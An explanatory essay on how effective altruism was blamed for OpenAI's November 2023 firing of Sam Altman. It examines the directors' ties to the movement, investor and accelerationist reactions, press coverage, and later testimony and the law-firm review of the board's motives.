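# The backlash against effective altruism after Sam Altman's firing in 2023

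## Effective altruism and its ties to the OpenAI board

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. Many investors, technology executives and journalists blamed the affair on effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement to which some of those directors had links. EA was already in trouble because earlier that month a jury had convicted its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. "EA" has since become a term of abuse in American arguments about AI policy, and by autumn 2026 officials in the Trump administration were using it against people who want AI regulated.

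### The movement and its opponents

Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to decide how money and time can do the most good. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. Effective altruists initially asked, roughly, how many lives a given sum could save, which led them to favour things like malaria nets. Some took well-paid jobs to give more away, most famously Bankman-Fried. Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’* mistook this for the whole movement, describing effective altruism as a plan for well-meaning people to get very rich and then donate.

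Part of the movement turned from present poverty to the far future. Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations is a leading moral priority. The usual argument for it is that if a trillion people could live after us, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 would save ten million lives in expectation, far more than an ordinary charity could. Longtermists therefore care a great deal about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and many of them came to see advanced AI as the largest such risk. Not everyone in EA accepts the argument, and people who expect dangerous AI systems within a couple of decades can worry about them without it, for the sake of people already alive.

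According to Nolan and Forlini, effective altruists joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind believing that AI could do humanity both enormous good and enormous harm, and many chose to work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced systems obedient to human instructions and values. EA organisations encouraged people to join these companies. The careers charity 80,000 Hours for a time recommended OpenAI as a place to have a large impact, according to *Why doesn't EA denounce OpenAI?*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

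Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as a retort to all this. The name parodies "effective altruism", and its earliest known use is in a newsletter that four pseudonymous writers published in May 2022. The best known of them posted as "Beff Jezos"; in December 2023 *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Supporters of e/acc want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. They mostly regard the risk of extinction from AI as negligible, and argue that even if it were not, many competing systems in a free market would contain it better than a government regulator could. The founders also claimed that life fulfils the universe's purpose by spreading and consuming ever more energy. By the summer of 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen had put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and the investor Garry Tan did the same.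 Supporters called people who think advanced AI may destroy humanity "doomers", and people who want its development slowed "decels", short for "decelerationists".

### How a nonprofit came to control OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders had considered a government project, which they thought politically hopeless, and a venture-backed start-up. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, they rejected the start-up because they did not want a single profit-making company to control the superintelligence they hoped to build.

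OpenAI's research turned out to need a great deal of capital, so in 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary, and its directors owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Most of the directors were independent and held no shares. Microsoft had committed about $10 billion and owned a minority stake, but it had no seat on the board. The directors would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's licence would stop covering new systems.

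Before Altman was fired, Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, discussed the potential for conflict in this arrangement. His comments are in Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023), which appears to reproduce an article from the technology news site VentureBeat. Casey said that the few nonprofits that own companies own them outright, so no minority shareholder can object to what they do. At OpenAI, however, Microsoft's commercial interest could conflict with the nonprofit's purpose.

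The board was able to remove Altman in November 2023 because OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors had left during 2023, so four votes were enough on the remaining board of six: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

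EA's largest funder once held a seat on OpenAI's board. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a foundation that mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and is now called Coefficient Giving, recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance work with one other director. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, since OpenAI had other large sources of income. It also thought that if powerful AI arrived early, an organisation building it would matter far more than one that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

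The two organisations were close in other ways. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left to found Anthropic, a rival company, and Karnofsky gave up his seat in 2021 because of his wife's part in it. (Christiano has since come back by another door: in 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed him to its board.)

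It is hard to tell how much the seat achieved. In an EA Forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, one commenter credited Karnofsky with getting OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but added that it is hard to establish what would have happened without him. The discussion also includes a recollection that Altman offered the seat as a friendly invitation, not in exchange for the funding.

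### Five days in November

Around noon in California on 17 November, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman told Altman on a video call that he was fired. In *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, OpenAI (2023) gave one public reason, which was that the board had concluded after a review that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no example and did not mention effective altruism or any dispute over AI safety, though they did invoke the nonprofit's mission. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit the same afternoon, as TheWrap reported in *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, and three senior researchers also resigned.

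Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Saturday, according to press accounts, the board agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, then let the deadline pass. On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, who had replaced Altman, was by now working to reinstate him. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. The board also approached Dario Amodei about a possible merger of OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined.

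Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new AI research team. On Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board stepped down. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman and publicly apologised for his part in the firing. Loyalty may not have been the staff's only motive. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out, in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, that the firing had derailed a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion.

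Late on 21 November the two sides reached an agreement, and Altman was chief executive again the next day. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by the economist Lawrence Summers and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chair. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, as Tech.co noted in *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise*. Altman also accepted an internal investigation into his conduct, and Microsoft received a non-voting board seat. Murati told a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting.

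### The four directors

Outsiders can check whether a job, board seat, grant or pledge links a person to an EA organisation. Whether that person is an effective altruist depends on what they believe, and the best evidence for that is how they describe themselves. Much of the commentary in November 2023 took such links to mean that a person was an effective altruist.

Helen Toner had clear ties to effective altruism. She worked as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy before joining the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Gizmodo noted that she had published a piece on an EA website in 2020 about staying motivated in the face of the world's problems. According to a commenter in the EA Forum thread *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, she and McCauley also sat on the five-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance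 of AI, a research group. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Open Philanthropy's old seat on the OpenAI board "later went to Helen Toner". The dates are consistent with this, since she joined in 2021, the year Karnofsky left. But the 2017 grant ran for three years, and Toner no longer worked for the foundation by the time she joined the board, so calling her its representative would be a stretch.

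Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur with a background in robotics, had the most formal tie of the four. She was on the board of Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which is roughly the closest thing the movement has to a headquarters. *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, in Scientific American, described her as having "deep ties" to EA, which seems fair. It is less clear how she got her OpenAI seat, and Alexander said he did not know.

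The effective altruist label is doubtful for Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Semafor, a news start-up, wrote in the week of the firing that he, Toner and McCauley all had "deep ties to effective altruism". Lovely examined the three points Semafor offered about D'Angelo: he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, he sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana, and he had voiced worries about AI like those common in EA. The article gave no links to support the last point. None of the long-time effective altruists whom Lovely asked thought D'Angelo was one of them. Lovely also searched the EA Forum and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. Mentions are a crude measure because they show whom people on the site discuss, not what those people believe, but the absence of any for D'Angelo is hard to reconcile with deep ties. Readers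 on the forum also disputed Semafor's claim.

D'Angelo's seat on Asana's board does connect him to an EA donor, but Asana makes software for managing office work and is not an EA organisation. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Sutskever, Murati and Altman himself also signed it, so the signature does not distinguish an EA faction from its opponents. Alexander judged that D'Angelo had never explicitly identified with EA or with the movement concerned about AI risk. By contrast, Summers, who joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, had said that he believed in effective altruism, though Alexander saw little sign that AI risk worried him.

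The evidence tying Ilya Sutskever to effective altruism was even weaker. He was a co-founder of OpenAI and helped to lead its team on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Semafor said only that his views on AI were "generally sympathetic to EA", and cited no job, board seat or grant that connected him to the movement. Lovely replied that by this standard Alan Turing, who also worried about superintelligent machines, would count as a sympathiser. This is a good reply, although Sutskever may have had some connection that nobody reported.

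Before Altman's firing, an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat, "None of our board members are effective altruists." Gizmodo confirms that the statement went to VentureBeat, and Fanatical Futurist carries it in full. The latter's article still lists Altman as chief executive and says OpenAI's 6 November developer conference took place the week before, which dates the article to within a few days of his firing on 17 November. The denial therefore cannot have been damage control after his dismissal, and EA was evidently already a sensitive subject at OpenAI while he was in charge.

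The spokesperson also said that the outside directors' dealings with the EA community concerned AI safety or involved offering "the perspective of someone not closely involved in the group". The spokesperson thus acknowledged ties to the community while denying that any director was an effective altruist. The denial looks right for D'Angelo. Lovely dismissed it as false because of Toner and McCauley, and the EA Forum writer who recalled the 80,000 Hours recommendation counted "at least two committed EAs" on the board. Neither cited a statement from the two women about their own beliefs, so the denial is doubtful but not disproved. The phrase "not closely involved" is harder to defend because McCauley helped govern the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent charity.

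## What investors, accelerationists and newspapers said

The directors had said only that Altman was not candid with them, so everyone else had to guess why they had fired him. Many people guessed that effective altruism was the reason, but they disagreed about what was wrong with it. Their complaints ranged from religious zeal to inexperience.

### Zeal, self-righteousness and inexperience

Just after the weekend of failed negotiations, Vinod Khosla, who co-founded Sun Microsystems and now runs the investment firm Khosla Ventures, criticized the board in an op-ed for The Information, a technology news site. He wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" could have delayed the benefits of AI, including free doctors for everyone. Without naming Helen Toner, he used her job title at Georgetown as an example of the fancy titles that he said give people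 a false sense of understanding how entrepreneurs innovate. Khosla also argued that the best companies follow their founders' vision and that good founders do far more good than bad ones do harm, an argument that could also apply against a board with no connection to effective altruism.

Khosla had money at stake. He introduced himself in the op-ed as OpenAI's first venture investor, and the NZ Herald reported that he invested US$50 million in 2019. According to Semafor, he had earlier been comfortable with OpenAI's structure, which let directors without shares dismiss a founder. He had also accepted some caution about AI. On 15 November, two days before the firing, he grudgingly endorsed President Biden's executive order on AI, calling it "okay", according to Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI*. His stake gave him a reason to resent the directors' decision whatever they believed,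 though it does not make him wrong about them.

Khosla repeated the charge on 12 December at a *Fortune* conference. *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk of sentient* (Robison, 2023) quotes him as saying that misinformed directors had been "applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". He thought a sentient AI was about as likely to kill everyone as an asteroid, and that China was a far greater worry. That month he gave the NZ Herald a different explanation, saying that "rogue board members" "personally didn't like Sam" and that there was "nothing high-minded" about what they did. The two explanations are compatible, but the second does not depend on the directors' philosophy. Reid Hoffman, another early investor and a former OpenAI director, was milder at the same conference, calling the firing "a failure of board governance".

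Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI start-up Cohere, objected to what he saw as the movement's self-righteousness. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cohere’s CEO Slams Effective Altruism in Wake of OpenAI Drama* (2023) quoted a letter he sent to his staff on 22 November, the day Altman got his job back. People who believe they are "uniquely qualified to benefit, or even save, humanity", Gomez wrote, "tend to be willing to take extreme actions towards that end". This charge is more interesting than Khosla's because it explains how good intentions could produce a reckless decision, but it is also very broad. OpenAI's own mission was to benefit all of humanity, so it is hard to see why the warning should apply to the directors and not to the executives.

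Gomez was also writing as a competitor. He told his staff that Cohere was not "distracted by fantastic stories about doomsdays and terminators", and he criticised AI start-ups that accept conditional funding from cloud companies, an arrangement much like OpenAI's with Microsoft.

Semafor's journalists complained that effective altruists lacked practical skill, whereas Gomez had feared they would do anything. They wrote of EA's "strange detachment from practical expertise" and judged its followers "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Garrison Lovely replied in Obsolete that two of the four directors who fired Altman, D'Angelo and Sutskever, held senior posts at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded. They were also the two with the weakest links to EA. Blaming the movement's inexperience would therefore mean assuming that Toner and McCauley had passed it on to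 them. Lovely did agree that the board had botched the firing and that effective altruists should have more respect for experience.

He also pointed out that Semafor had reported Bankman-Fried's backing of a prediction market popular with effective altruists without mentioning that Bankman-Fried had once been its own largest outside investor. Bankman-Fried had supplied $10 million of the $25 million Semafor raised before its launch.

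Semafor's strongest source was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had put millions into EA-linked nonprofits and AI start-ups. Semafor presented him as a backer of the movement who now questioned the merits of running companies on its philosophy. Tallinn said the crisis "highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended. Some effective altruists objected that he was criticising a form of governance, not EA. The quotation mostly supports them, since a person can share the movement's fears about AI and still conclude that a volunteer board will not hold out against investors and staff. That conclusion is, if anything, an argument for binding regulation. But Tallinn did call such schemes "EA-motivated", so Semafor had not invented the connection. He also said he was still confused about what had happened.

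### Accelerationists and "doomers"

Supporters of effective accelerationism were much less confused. About eight hours after the firing, an AI entrepreneur named Christian Lewis posted, "We really are at war now. This is the doomer terrorist opening salvo." *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds's early 2024 feature for *The Independent*, collects this and similar posts. One popular account said the doomers had won, while Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, thought they had ruined themselves.

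Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, posted "E/acc!" on the afternoon of Saturday 18 November. In October he had published a manifesto of some 5,200 words on the benefits of technology, in which he called preventing an AI that would have saved lives "a form of murder". Lichtenberg (2023) followed his activity over the weekend for *Fortune* in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Andreessen reposted a thread that originated with Matt Parlmer, the head of a manufacturing company, who told "doomer people" that they had "shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt" and could expect to be excluded from polite company.

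In his reply to Parlmer, Verdon wrote, "This was always their plan," and listed its stages as "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He offered no evidence of a plan. He then predicted, "Now no one will trust EAs and Doomers ever again", and advised his readers to make sure their own boards were friendly to e/acc. Elsewhere he repeatedly called EA a "death cult", although he himself described e/acc as a "meta-religion". Dodds mentions a businessman who called e/acc "a cult".

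Some of this anger was more about who should control companies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and ally of Elon Musk, wanted OpenAI turned into an ordinary corporation, with a board of founders and investors "who have skin in the game". Verdon had similar views. Fortune (2023) reported that in late December he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was "for billionaires" and compared their power to "proof-of-stake voting", which some cryptocurrencies use to give more say to people who hold more coins. A nonprofit board whose members owned nothing would have offended people who thought this way even if all its members had been accelerationists.

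Mike Solana's *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, in the newsletter Pirate Wires, was perhaps the most hostile account. Solana wrote that "a handful of decel cult members hacked the non-profit entity" to save the world from an imaginary demon. He argued that effective altruists had begun with evidence-based charity, until fear of AI overtook their other causes, which is a fair, if rude, summary of how part of the movement changed. He also argued that because OpenAI's directors held no shares, they had no financial reason to protect the company and were free to seek status among fellow believers. This is speculation about motives, and it fits D'Angelo badly, since he had no evident ties to effective altruism. Solana kept to his account even though he quoted OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, as denying that the board had acted over the company's safety practices.

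Solana then criticised his own side. He noticed that the technology industry had settled on a single opinion within hours, and that people who disliked centralised power were cheering for Microsoft. "Our own cult, perhaps?" he asked. He still thought a giant corporation would probably be a better owner of powerful AI than the old board.

### What the labels mean

Verdon's prediction about "EAs and Doomers" shows how the labels ran together. He listed two groups, but he gave them one plan and one "shot", as though anybody in either group had taken part in the firing. The words actually pick out different people:

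- An effective altruist may spend a career on malaria without forming any view about AI.
- A doomer may share the fears of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google so that he could warn about superintelligent systems, without sharing EA's approach to charity.
- A decel wants a slowdown, which a doomer may not. Altman had signed the statement about extinction and was still racing to build the technology, so he might count as a doomer but hardly as a decel.
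- "Safety advocate" is the vaguest of the four. It can cover people who fear extinction, and also people who care about present harms such as biased software and think the talk of extinction is a distraction.

The groups do overlap, and Toner's career is one example. But the effective altruists who had joined AI companies were helping to build the systems, so "decel" was an odd label for them.

Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, described the confusion between effective altruism and AI safety in *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed. She wrote that "effective altruists" had emerged "as one synonym for so-called 'AI safety' advocates, or 'AI doomers'". Though she has no fondness for EA, she warned in a footnote that definitions of AI safety often contradict each other, and that the vast majority of people who care about responsible AI are not effective altruists.

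### How far the newspapers went

The *New York Times* was among the more careful newspapers, reporting connections that readers could check. It wrote that McCauley and Toner "have ties to the Rationalist and Effective Altruist movements", and that this community worries AI could one day destroy humanity. Rationalists are a mostly online community, overlapping with EA, who try to reason better and have long discussed the dangers of AI. Platformer was also restrained. It said that the two women had worked in the EA movement and that the movement's reputation had already collapsed.

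On 21 November, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) quoted the *Times* sentence in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, and by the end of the essay he had moved from ties to beliefs, writing of "the rationalists who toppled Altman". He argued that OpenAI had become "a fight between God and Money". He compared the debate over AI risk with Scientology, though he allowed that most people working on existential risk were probably not true believers. His point about institutions was that once the funding and jobs in a field all favour one view, a few believers are enough to keep it going.

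Bloomberg's report on Gomez said the board "included proponents of the philosophy", without naming them, and added that other critics blamed the movement's "ends justify the means" thinking for harm and fraud. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), a press review of 30 November, described Toner as "seen as a leading figure" in effective altruism but did not identify who saw her that way. Her ties to the movement make her an insider, but they are not enough to make her a leader. The same review divided the field into people who fear an all-powerful AI and "accelerationists" led by Yann LeCun, a prominent researcher at Meta. This leaves little room for people who think extinction is unlikely but still want AI companies regulated.

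The Free Press called two of OpenAI's directors supporters of effective altruism, which is defensible. It also attributed "the e/acc mindset" to almost all of the employees who had signed a letter threatening to leave. But signing the letter showed only that someone wanted the board gone and Altman back. Sutskever, who had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, signed it too.

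Other publications blamed a belief for the crisis outright. The *Wall Street Journal* did so on 22 November in the headline *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023). The Daily Beast's headline, *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, left less room for other causes, although the article still asked what had justified removing Altman if there was no misconduct. *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) added a comparison with FTX. *Fortune* published it on 20 November, before anyone knew who would end up running OpenAI.

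Opinion writers made the harshest attacks. In *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, a column for the online magazine *Spiked*, Andrew Orlowski told readers to imagine a cross between the QAnon conspiracy movement and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. He wrote that OpenAI's board "consists of EA enthusiasts" and had the power to destroy the company if it strayed from EA's principles. The directors were in fact bound by OpenAI's own mission, and the board he was describing had included Altman and Brockman. As evidence that EA was a cult, Orlowski cited the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting that some effective altruists live together or start businesses together, which many other people in San Francisco also do.

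*Wired* returned to the subject in March 2024 with *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, an essay by the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar. The magazine tied it to Bankman-Fried's sentencing and invited readers to put his "ruinous philosophy on trial" as well. *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (Schliesser, 2024) called the essay one of two "mighty takedowns" to appear at the time, but also found a critical reply by the Bristol philosopher Richard Pettigrew "rather sensible". Wenar's essay shows how low the movement's standing had fallen by then, but it is not evidence about why four directors fired Altman.

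### Critics of both camps

Some writers sided with neither camp. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* attributed the picture of altruists fighting accelerationists to the media. On 27 November Cory Doctorow (2023) wrote in *The real AI fight* that the two camps were "in vigorous agreement about something genuinely stupid". The philosopher Émile Torres, a former rationalist, told Dodds that the camps' debate was "a family dispute" that left out questions about discrimination and the environmental harm of AI.

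White made the fullest case, writing in Citation Needed that both philosophies put "a thin philosophical veneer" on the technology industry's usual greed. An effective altruist can defend almost any well-paid job by promising to give the money away, and an accelerationist can defend almost any product by pointing to the lives that progress will save. White also argued that both camps take superhuman AI for granted, and that this suits the companies because arguments about the end of the world draw attention away from underpaid workers and artists whose rights are eroding. She is persuasive about how conveniently such ideas serve rich people, but the ideas could still be correct, and her argument does not settle whether advanced AI is dangerous.

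The opinion piece in Scientific American also blamed money, although it was kinder to the old board, whose members it described as "technological idealists". It said "a conspiracy of extremely rich people" had forced a nonprofit to reverse a personnel decision they disliked. It named Khosla among the powerful men who had objected, and called the outcome a resounding victory for effective accelerationists. The pressure from investors was real, but the piece conceded that nobody outside really knew why the directors had fired Altman. Its account of the power of money therefore explains his return much better than his dismissal.

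## Whether effective altruism caused the firing, and whether FTX was a fair comparison

Critics who blamed effective altruism for the firing claimed that some of OpenAI's directors had ties to the movement, and that those directors fired Altman because of what effective altruists believe about the risks of AI. The first claim is true of Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The second was a guess in November 2023, but the people involved have since talked to journalists and testified under oath, and some of their documents from the time have become public.

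The charge also lumped together three things that may have had different causes: the decision to fire Altman, the directors' clumsy handling of it, and their defeat within five days. For example, inexperience could explain why the directors botched the firing, but not why they wanted it.

### Why four directors voted against Altman

Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman by themselves, because the dismissal took four votes. To explain the firing, EA would also have to explain the votes of Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, whose links to the movement were weak at best.

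On 1 October 2025, Sutskever gave a deposition in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. That changed when several directors left during 2023. Sutskever talked to the three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. At the trial in May 2026, he said he had discussed Altman's removal "for a long time" with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

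The memo is probably the best single piece of evidence about motive. Sutskever wrote it before the firing, for three readers, and was careful to keep it secret, so he was not writing a public excuse. He also had a lot to lose, as unsealed court exhibits suggest that he held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares, according to Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

The memo is weaker as proof that Altman was a liar. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her stories with the other people they concerned. He wrote that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. He said in the deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But even if the directors were wrong about Altman, they could still have fired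 him for the reasons in the memo.

Murati's complaints went back even further, to September 2022, when she wrote a list of criticisms, apparently for Altman, about constant panic and changing priorities. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports her testimony that her concerns were "completely management related". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she also said Altman had at times deceived her and others, but that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. Murati now runs her own AI company and had reason to play down her part in a failed coup, but her 2022 list is hard to explain as a cover for EA motives.

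D'Angelo had grievances too. Toner testified that in April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down, because his company's chatbot service, Poe, gave him a conflict of interest. Toner thought this was an excuse, since the directors had already agreed that such a product was acceptable and D'Angelo had recently become more active in overseeing the company. Later, other investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. He followed up, and the board learned that the fund was owned by Altman, supposedly an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. This is Toner's account rather than D'Angelo's, but it offers a possible reason for his vote other than effective altruism.

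Toner first explained her reasons at length in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright. The board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", Fortune (2024) reported. She also accused him of hiding his ownership of the fund and giving the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. Each incident had an innocent-sounding explanation, she said, but eventually "all four of us who fired him" stopped believing him (quoted in Gizmodo). She testified similarly in 2026 that there was "no one single cause", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

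Toner has an obvious interest in being remembered as a director who caught a dishonest executive, and not as a zealot. So does McCauley, who told the court of "buckets of concerns" about Altman, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. But what they said in public fits what Sutskever had written in private, and Shivon Zilis, a former director who did not take part in the firing, also testified that the board had objected to learning of ChatGPT's release so late. (Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has children with him, so she was hardly neutral in his lawsuit.)

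Altman disputes the accusation. He told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with him against Musk. But the case concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether he had misled his directors. Musk's lawyers also had a reason to dwell on Altman's honesty, since Musk owned a rival AI company.

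### What the official review found

In December 2023 OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the firing. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", nor out of worry about the pace of development. The lawyers attributed it to a loss of trust in Altman and concluded that the directors' 17 November statement gave their reasons accurately. They found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

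If the summary is right, the second premise of the charge is false. But OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion, because a company that sells AI would rather not tell customers that its directors fired the chief executive over safety. It also never released a full report. In *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), Farrow and Marantz of *The New Yorker* wrote that the two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, joined the board after close conversations with Altman. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the investigation "mostly fake" in *OpenAI #16* and thought its purpose was to acquit Altman.

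That may be too harsh, since the review confirmed that the old board had been truthful about its reasons, which a whitewash would not need to do. According to OODAloop (2024), Taylor also told reporters that the review had found the old board "acted in good faith". Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", in a statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Both sides thus treated trust as the central issue, but they disagreed about whether Altman had deserved to lose it.

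### The evidence that AI risk mattered

It would still be a mistake to conclude that safety had nothing to do with the firing. In her deposition McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to it:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that OpenAI's internal safety board had approved three enhancements to its GPT-4 model.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without a safety review.
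- He did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He claimed that OpenAI's legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review.

Four of the six complaints concern safety. But most of those four were that Altman had misinformed the directors about a safety procedure, not that a product was about to hurt anyone, so the WilmerHale finding and McCauley's testimony can both be true. A director who had never heard of effective altruism might also object to false reports about safety reviews, as an airline's director would.

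The dispute over the safety expert is better evidence for the critics. OpenAI considered four specialists, including Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy. Toner testified that Altman mostly proposed people with commercial start-up experience, and that he contributed to the deadlock. This was a real disagreement about what sort of person should control OpenAI, and some of the candidates came from circles close to EA.

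The directors' beliefs about AI also affected how much Altman's honesty mattered to them. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* reports that Sutskever told another director Altman was not the right person to have "his finger on the button". Sutskever concluded that Altman's behaviour did not create conditions for building a safe AGI. During the weekend of negotiations, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and did not want his "hand on agi". People who thought OpenAI made an ordinary product might have tolerated a slippery chief executive who was making the company enormously valuable. The directors thought he might end up in charge of the most dangerous technology in history. But OpenAI was founded on that belief about the technology, and Sutskever held it without any documented tie to EA.

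In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her, so the two did not begin that autumn as allies in a single faction. By Toner's account, Altman then began lying to other directors to push her out, and the alleged remark by McCauley is part of this episode. The quarrel had begun over AI policy but was now about honesty. Toner also had a personal reason to act, because she was in danger of losing her seat.

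The most damaging evidence against Toner concerns what she said after the firing. Sutskever recalled OpenAI's executives telling the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, roughly, that destroying it would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more bluntly. To an investor this must have sounded like fanaticism, but it was a defensible reading of the directors' legal duty, which was to humanity and not to the company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at that moment his answer was "definitely" no. The remark shows how much Toner would risk once the fight had begun, but it is weaker evidence of why she voted to fire Altman and no evidence of why the other three directors did.

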